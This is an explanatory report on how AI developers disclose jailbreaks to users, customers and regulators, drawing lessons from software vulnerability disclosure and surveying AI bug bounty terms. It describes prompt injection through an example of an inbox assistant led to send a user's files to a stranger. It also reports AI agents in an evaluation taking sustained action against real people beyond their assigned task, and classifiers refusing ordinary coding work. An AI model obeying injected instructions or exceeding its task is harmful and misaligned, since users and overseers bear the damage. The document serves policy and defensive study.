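# Disclosure to users, customers and regulators after a jailbreak of a commercial AI system

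## What a jailbreak is and who might need to know about it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own servers and sell access to individuals and to businesses that build the models into their own products. The models can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of that would help a criminal. Each company therefore uses training, filters, monitoring and access rules as safeguards to limit what its deployed models will do. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Someone who finds one may report it to the company, post it online, sell it or use it. Once the company knows, it has to decide whom else to tell, how soon, and in how much detail.

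### Safeguards and the ways past them

Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic adds access controls, after-the-fact monitoring, and safety classifiers as further safeguards. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that scans a conversation and blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous.

A classifier can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and the developer can choose which mistake it would rather have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. As a result, users encounter refusals during ordinary coding work. Because of the margin, someone can also get past a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous, which is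 why jailbreaks need grading.

As a harmless example, suppose a publisher offers a reading assistant, forbids it to reveal how any novel ends, and adds an overly broad filter that blocks nearly all talk of plots. A reader who gets the assistant to repeat a back-cover blurb by wording a question oddly has found a minor jailbreak, because the filter failed but the publisher didn't mind the blurb being shared. A wording that reveals the ending of only one novel is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets the assistant to reveal any ending in the catalogue.

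*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, calls an attack "universal" if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks. A universal jailbreak for hacking may therefore be useless for chemical weapons. People also disagree about whether a given trick is a jailbreak at all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

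### Three events that share a vocabulary

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that recent incidents had damaged public trust in AI. Its examples were AI agents that had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". In a jailbreak, a person bypasses the safeguards, rather than the AI itself. This difference is important for disclosure because it changes who the victim is.

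In cases of misuse, a user gets past the safeguards to do harm with the model's help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. The victims are the people harmed by the weapon or malware, and often they are not the developer's customers. A notice to every customer would miss those victims and would reach the attacker, who is a customer.

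Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection targets the user. Somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, and instructions in one of the messages cause it to send the user's files to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong but is harmed, perhaps along with the business customer whose product contained the assistant. Warning users makes obvious sense here, much as it does after an ordinary data breach.

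Other failures involve no attacker. A model might delete files it should have left alone, or make a purchase nobody authorised. The harm usually falls on the user, but it can also affect other people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this in one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the task the institute had set them.

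Developers already treat these as separate engineering problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports separate results for resistance to jailbreaks, resistance to prompt injection, and harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. A fix for one problem may do nothing for the others. Likewise, a disclosure rule that suits one may not suit another. A rule to "tell the affected users" is sensible after a prompt injection but means almost nothing after a jailbreak.

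### Flaws and incidents

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between flaws and incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on the safety or security of an AI system, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a lock that opens with a hairpin has a flaw from the day it leaves the factory, but there is no incident until someone uses that flaw to commit a burglary.

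Under these definitions, a jailbreak is a flaw. It becomes part of an incident when somebody uses it and harm follows. Incidents can also happen without a jailbreak, as AISI's did.

The definition of an incident includes policy violations, which blurs the line between a jailbreak and an incident. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, even probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. Read literally, the definition would therefore count a researcher's successful test as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Most legal reporting duties avoid this problem by covering only listed kinds of incident, usually those involving serious harm. As a result, a developer who knows of a dangerous jailbreak may in many cases have no duty to tell a regulator until someone is hurt.

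Misuse adds a further difficulty, because the developer may see that a jailbreak worked but never learn what the user did next. A duty to disclose that begins when harm occurs therefore depends on evidence that is often held outside the company, by the police or by a victim who doesn't know that an AI model played a part.

### Why "report every jailbreak" does not work

The number of jailbreaks makes it hard to require developers to report every one they learn of, although that would be simpler than keeping the distinction.

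AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. However, jailbreaking has become more laborious. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak with a technique that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new technique. A novice would presumably need far longer.

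The figure comes from two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is easy to read too much into it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation). Resistance came mostly from the effort and money developers put into it.

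Testers have kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI built one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version held. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's documentation that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

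OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fails to refuse about one in twelve.

The best evidence that a model can resist jailbreaks concerns Fable 5. At the end of June 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, although Anthropic still wrote that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. In July, FAR.AI tested four models with a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the likely cost above $14,000 but added that this was "not a certificate of safety".

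AISI's testers repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, but FAR.AI's toolkit could not do so afterwards. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. The method may too, since a toolkit of known tricks will miss an attack that a patient expert invents. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" depends on how the testers searched as much as on the model.

Jailbreaks that are less than universal are much more common. 0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in AI systems, keeps a stock of jailbreaks and tries them on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tried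 attacks spread over several turns of conversation and found that some succeeded against every leading model it tested. Against the most resistant, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 7.89% of attempts succeeded.

A rule to report every jailbreak would have produced 130 reports about one model from one programme's collection. The rule would also have to define what counts as a separate jailbreak. FAR.AI's toolkit found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models by recombining the same building blocks, and it is hard to say whether those are hundreds of flaws or a handful. A regulator that received many reports of minor jailbreaks could easily miss a universal one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have both warned that sorting such reports carries significant overheads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

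A disclosure duty that covers only jailbreaks would also miss cases where no jailbreak was needed. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly. A workable duty needs a threshold based on what an attacker gains, and Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale for this purpose.

### Who could use the information

A threshold settles which jailbreaks are worth telling someone about. Whom to tell depends on what that person could do.

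Each developer currently decides for itself how quickly to fix a jailbreak, but a regulator could set a deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that independent information about jailbreaks would give governments a basis for such deadlines.

Business customers could switch off an exposed feature until the fix arrives. They also know what the model is connected to, which the developer may not. The same jailbreak might be trivial in a shop's help desk but serious in a product with access to patient records. The NCSC and AISI list as an open question how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is in use.

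Whether individual users need to know depends on the kind of event. After a prompt injection, they could check their accounts for actions they never asked for. After a jailbreak that helped a stranger write malware, they can do very little, and if they received many such notices they would probably learn to ignore the one that mattered.

Other developers could test their own models against the same technique. This may be the most useful step, since one technique can work on many companies' models, but the present system handles it badly. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers a shared flaw has to report it separately to each affected company.

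Members of the public need to know how many serious jailbreaks there were, how bad they were, and how long the repairs took, but not how the attacks were done. With that information they could judge whether a company's claims about its safeguards are accurate, and choose products or press their representatives accordingly. Other developers need at least enough of the method to reproduce the attack, while a business customer can act on a description of the affected feature. Attackers can also read anything disclosed to the public, and a developer cannot take back a working method once it is released.

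## How software companies disclose security flaws, and what the evidence shows

Since the 1980s, software companies have had to decide how much to tell customers about a security flaw, knowing that attackers will read the same notice. They usually rely on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. The practice is old enough that researchers have measured some of its effects.

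### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored video file lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a popular video player. The researcher writes to the company that makes the player (the vendor) to explain how to reproduce the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it, because some reports are mistaken, too vague to reproduce, or about something the vendor is already fixing. If the flaw is real, the vendor decides how urgent it is and writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw.

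In the meantime, the researcher and the vendor observe an embargo, meaning they keep the flaw from the public. The vendor may tell other companies that need to fix it too, such as a phone maker that uses the same video code. That helps the phone's owners, but *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that leaks become more likely with every extra party and the longer the embargo lasts. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors.

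Before publication, the flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Many large vendors number the flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC can do it for vendors that don't. The number lets a bank's security team, a news article and an automated scanner refer to the same flaw without confusion.

On the agreed date, the vendor publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and how to get the patch. The researcher often publishes an account too. Users remain exposed until they install the patch, and many take weeks or months to do so.

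CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which everyone involved repeatedly asks what to do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

### CERT/CC and the 45-day default

CERT/CC was set up after the first large attack on the internet. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, knocked out thousands of computers. According to Communications of the ACM, a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, then recommended a response team staffed around the clock. The team was formed on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later as a service for research users of the network and a prototype for similar teams elsewhere. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since, according to its *CERT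 Guide to CVD*.

For its first twelve years, CERT/CC generally did not disclose a flaw until the vendor had a patch, and researchers complained that some vendors took this as permission to delay patches. In October 2000, it announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws, that it would now disclose flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000).

CERT/CC still uses that period by default. It shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw, and lengthens it if the fix requires a change to a shared technical standard. If a vendor ignores the report, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies that use the vendor's code, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. Vendors and reporters usually see a draft one or two weeks before publication. A vendor that disagrees with the assessment can have its own statement published alongside it.

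CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues against making its 45-day disclosure deadline either shorter or longer. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline wouldn't get many more flaws fixed, and announcing an unfixed flaw that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. But if people who find flaws see no responsible way to disclose them, they will publish them anyway, often with working attack code, to force the vendor to act.

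CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, runs a service that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists AI among the kinds of product the service covers.

### Full disclosure against secrecy

The 45-day rule was a compromise in a years-long argument on mailing lists like Bugtraq. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every detail published immediately, mainly because of how vendors behaved. In a 2007 essay that called full disclosure a "damned good idea", the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that before researchers began to publish, companies ignored their reports, denied the flaws or threatened to sue, because an unpublished flaw did them no harm. Supporters added that attackers may well have found the flaw already, in which case secrecy hides it only from customers, who could at least switch the feature off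 if they knew.

Those who favoured secrecy worried that published details would help attackers. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the people who wrote that year's worms had relied on attack code published by researchers. Culp thought administrators needed only the patch, much as a person can treat a headache with aspirin without knowing how headaches work. Because most users patch late, a published method keeps working against them for a long time.

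Both camps could be right, because they were partly arguing about different questions. One cared about how fast vendors produce fixes, and the other about what attackers do in the meantime. CERT/CC compromised on how much to disclose as well as when. Government Technology reported in 2000 that the organization would publish flaws but continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to attack them.

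Much of the disagreement over embargoes is about how often two people independently find the same flaw. If this almost never happens, an embargo protects users for as long as everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, but if it happens very often, the embargo mostly protects the vendor.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. The team's researchers had previously let vendors choose when to make a flaw public, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team described these results as not "particularly compelling" in a policy document that it has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019).

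So the team gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under the version of the policy it used from 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 more days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. If a vendor missed the deadline, the team published the flaw unfixed, unless a patch was due within the next 14 days. By July 2025 it had granted only ten extensions in 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

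The team thinks publishing an unfixed flaw has a roughly neutral short-term effect on users' safety. Breaking into a modern device usually takes several flaws in combination, and the team typically publishes only one. An attacker skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have broken in without the published one. However, the team has a policy to defend, and its argument depends on the required skill being rare.

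Project Zero's deadline seems to get vendors to patch flaws promptly. Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under the deadline by July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% in time, and the other 95 became public without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures have no comparison group, and Project Zero chose the two vendors as examples. The team also concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's, which would make the deadline look more effective than it is.

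In July 2025 Project Zero announced that it would add an early notice to its disclosure process (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, it would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the date the deadline expires. It would leave out technical details to avoid showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

The early notice was meant to address a delay that the 90-day deadline didn't affect. A company that makes phone chips might fix its driver in a month, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update. With an early notice, the phone maker knows that a fix is coming and that it should ask about it. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the idea. It does show that there is an option between full disclosure and silence, in which a company announces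 that a flaw exists and starts a public countdown without describing the flaw.

The notices also let readers see how quickly vendors fix flaws. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from that year with a recorded fix time, and the median was 42 days. Another 44 were still open and within the deadline. Six were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

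### Flaws on the company's own servers

When customers run software themselves, they have to install each patch. In a hosted service, such as webmail or a cloud database, the vendor repairs its own servers and protects every customer at once. For years vendors mostly did not announce flaws fixed this way. The CVE catalogue had developed to tell customers which updates they needed, and these fixes required no action from them. Vendors also avoided some embarrassment by not announcing the flaws.

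When providers fixed flaws without telling customers, the customers could not judge how often their provider made serious mistakes. Fixing a flaw stops later intruders from using it, but customers who never hear of the flaw have no reason to check whether someone used it earlier.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start giving CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers did not need to do anything (Microsoft Security Response Center, *Toward greater transparency*, 2024). The CVE programme also adopted new rules telling vendors to number any flaw that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers had to act. Google Cloud followed later that year. It adds the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that customers do not need to act, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

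A 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* shows how much detail such a notice contains. BigQuery, a data service, and two related products lacked a permission check, which could have let someone with an account take over another customer's repository. Google rated the flaw critical, gave it an identifying number and reported that it had already fixed the affected services. The notice informs customers of what was at risk and how serious the flaw was without giving attackers much they could use.

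Cloud services are the ordinary software most similar to a hosted AI model. The AI developer can change the safeguards for everybody at once, so a notice after the repair doesn't expose customers who are slow to update. The comparison is weaker on what counts as a repair, because a blocked jailbreak may work again if reworded.

A universal jailbreak also affects an unusually large number of people, because every business that builds on the model is exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes safe reporting of security flaws, discussed the one that AISI found in GPT-5.5. The bulletin argues that existing intake forms, severity scores and timelines were never meant for a flaw that affects so many downstream customers, and that handling one requires coordination between many parties.

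### What publication does to vendors and attackers

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, is the best-known test of whether publishing a flaw makes vendors release patches sooner. They used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a company that hosted Bugtraq. For each unpatched flaw, they estimated the chance that the vendor would release a patch at that moment, and compared the chance before and after the flaw became public.

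Publishing a flaw raised the vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, a steady daily chance of 1% would mean an average wait of 100 days, while 2.5% would mean 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

Flaws were not chosen for early publication at random, so part of the difference may come from which flaws become public early. For example, attacks on a flaw might both make it public and push the vendor to fix it quickly. Still, the effect is large, the paper also reports it in another dataset, and it agrees with what CERT/CC and Project Zero say of their own experience.

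Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar used attack data from decoy computers and found that attacks on a previously secret flaw spiked when the vendor patched it, then declined. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so releasing one is a partial disclosure even if the vendor publishes no details.

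In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied records of the files that 11 million computers around the world had downloaded. They picked out malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked when each file had first appeared. If a file was circulating before the flaw became public, someone had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Eleven of them had not previously been linked to such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

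This result partly supports each side of the old dispute. Secrecy had not kept capable attackers out, and it had left their victims without warning for almost a year. But those early attacks mostly hit few computers, and publication gave the method to everyone else. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the 100,000 figure is the largest increase in the study, well above what a typical flaw would show. Publication and patching also tend to happen together, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the advisory and how much from attackers studying the patch.

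Together, the studies suggest that publication speeds up repairs but also increases attacks. Once a fix exists, the attacks mainly affect users who haven't installed it. A hosted service has no such users, so the case for publishing after a complete repair is stronger there than for the software in these studies.

### How fast attackers move now

All three datasets come from a period when attackers took longer to exploit flaws. Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch's release to exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, counted 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% the year before.

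AI has since shortened the interval further. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that a website was being probed for a type of flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for it in public for discussion (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Discussing a fix normally takes a few days, and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. He then found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw if he told them roughly what it was about.

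Madhavapeddy's experience calls into question the assumption behind Project Zero's early notices, that knowing only that a flaw exists doesn't help attackers. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to flaws. This is one person's experience with open-source code, which an AI agent can read line by line. A notice that names only a large product also reveals less than a hint about the type of flaw. But how much a company can safely reveal now depends on what an attacker's AI can do with a hint.

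The people who handle reports are under strain too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Willison quotes him as estimating that about three quarters contained something worth looking at. Getting a CVE number used to take him two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. CVE submissions overall were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than the year before, according to *Policy Pulse*. NIST, the US standards agency that adds severity scores and other details to the entries, gave up on doing so for a backlog of roughly 29,000 entries.

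### Whether the 90-day embargo survives

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero decided that 90 days had become too long to wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would cut the wait for every flaw to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team immediately ended the extra 30 days it had allowed for installing patches, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. It is also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

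Vendors worried that if the deadline were cut suddenly, attackers would find out about unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also worried that vendors would fix flaws with a deadline before more severe flaws without one, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepted enough of these concerns to phase the change in over fourteen months.

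Of the 57 flaws on the team's own list with recorded fix times in 2026, vendors fixed 36 within 60 days, but only 19 within 30. At that pace, two thirds of the 57 would have become public without a patch under the 2028 rule, though the rule is meant to make vendors fix flaws faster.

Three days later Anthropic also shortened its disclosure deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. The company will still negotiate deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and it keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

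Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic gives vendors less time for the worst flaws. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, argues that the deadline shouldn't depend on severity, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic's rule seems better if vendors can't fix everything at once, because it shows them which flaws to fix first. Project Zero needs this rule less, since it reports only substantial flaws.

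Both organisations say they are moving because independent rediscovery is becoming common. The rates in the following example are invented, but they show how rediscovery affects an embargo. If other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of λ per day, the chance that nobody else has found it after T days is e^(−λT). If rediscovery takes 1,000 days on average, a 90-day embargo has a 91% chance of ending before anyone else finds the flaw. If it takes 60 days, that chance falls to 22%, while a 30-day embargo would still have a 61% chance. The right length for an embargo depends heavily on the actual rate, but Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising without giving a figure.

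Others resist speeding up disclosure to match AI. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI cannot override a process that depends on people and trust. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, based on work with the programming language PHP. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Someone still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything, and at a small open-source project that may be one volunteer. But a flaw doesn't stay secret longer because maintainers need more time. If attackers find it on day 20, users are exposed that day, even if the embargo runs longer.

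### When harm has already happened

Advisories cover flaws, but once someone uses a flaw to steal personal data, the theft is an incident and different rules apply. In 2003, California became the first US state to require companies to notify people whose data had been stolen, and the other states followed over the next fifteen years.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used that staggered adoption as a natural experiment in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using identity-theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

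The reduction is modest, and FTC complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain and a notification law may prompt more of them to. The reduction could have come from people who froze their credit after a warning, or from companies that improved their security to avoid having to send one. The second possibility matters for disclosure generally, because it means a duty to notify can do some good even if nobody reads the letters.

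The law works only if companies obey it, and the ride-hailing company Uber tried hard to evade it. In 2015 Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach, and Sullivan helped prepare the company's answers. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security.

Ten days later a hacker emailed him to say that Uber had a serious flaw. The hacker and a partner had used stolen login details to download data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and they wanted at least $100,000.

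Uber's bug bounty programme paid outsiders for reporting flaws, with a usual maximum of $10,000. Sullivan's team used it to pay the two hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. This made the theft and ransom look like a researcher's report and reward. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people whose data had been stolen.

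The arrangement lasted a year, until Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made the breach public in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

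Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the NDAs had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld both convictions. Access is lawful only if the hackers had permission at the time, and a contract signed later cannot provide it.

The case made security chiefs nervous about personal liability, and official advice on confidentiality has since become firmer. In July 2026, the NSA, CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands announced a guide that covers online services as well as software makers (NSA, 2026). CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that the guide advises companies against blanket restrictions such as NDAs and suggests that they state their embargo periods openly.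 CERT/CC tells researchers to consider the legal implications of an NDA before reporting anything. Some AI developers attach NDAs to their bounties.

The Uber ruling is narrow. Sullivan hid a data theft from an agency that was investigating his company at the time. A company that pays an honest researcher for reporting a flaw, fixes it and does not disclose it commits neither of the offences Sullivan was convicted of.

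## How companies learn of jailbreaks from outsiders

A company can disclose only the jailbreaks it knows about, and it hears of many from people who don't work there. Suppose a biologist who uses a chatbot for work accidentally finds a wording that gets it to answer questions about dangerous pathogens. The biologist wants the developer to fix the problem and other developers to check their own models. Both outcomes depend on whether the developer accepts such reports and what agreement the biologist has to sign first.

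### Finding somewhere to send a report

Many AI companies offer no way to report a flaw of any kind. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. They searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web, and found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their reporting rules.

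Companies that build their own models did better. Only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI. But eight of the 11 policies that addressed jailbreaks by name put them out of scope. By contrast, ten of the 14 policies that addressed prompt injection accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that addressed model theft and all nine that addressed unauthorised access to data.

Eleven policies is a small sample, and a written policy doesn't show how a company handles the excluded reports it receives anyway. Still, the pattern makes commercial sense, because stolen data hurts the company's customers and a stolen model hurts the company, while the victims of a jailbreak often have no connection to either. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved harmful content, which companies often exclude from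 their policies.

The data end in August 2025, when companies were quickly rewriting their terms on AI flaws. More than fifteen had already changed them that year.

### The terms at five developers

OpenAI has a public Safety Bug Bounty, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks. The company launched it in March to pay for reports of other problems, such as prompt injections that hijack a victim's assistant in at least half of attempts (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks go to a private programme on biological risks, which OpenAI made permanent in July, doubling the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the earlier version, offered the full reward for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's test questions. Its non-disclosure agreement covered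 "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty, which is for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but it gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. It has two separate programmes for them. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. The other, which opened in the summer of 2026, is for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

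The other three companies, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), pay nothing for jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks from the dedicated AI bounty it started in October 2025 but encourages people to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes Meta's bounty as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Meta still excluded jailbreaks. SpaceXAI also excludes them from its bounty. In a contact file on its website, xAI directed people to email its safety team.

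| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | Who grades | May the researcher publish or warn other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Universal | Yes | OpenAI | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, biological | Universal | Yes | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Any cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | No | Anthropic | May warn others; may publish at an agreed time |
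| Google, AI bounty | None | – | – | – |
| Meta, bounty | None | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, safety email | Any | None stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two NDA-bound programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms ask only for biological jailbreaks. A jailbreak that helped only with chemical weapons would apparently earn nothing from any of the five, unless a developer made an exception or was running a special campaign.

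### Anthropic's two sets of rules

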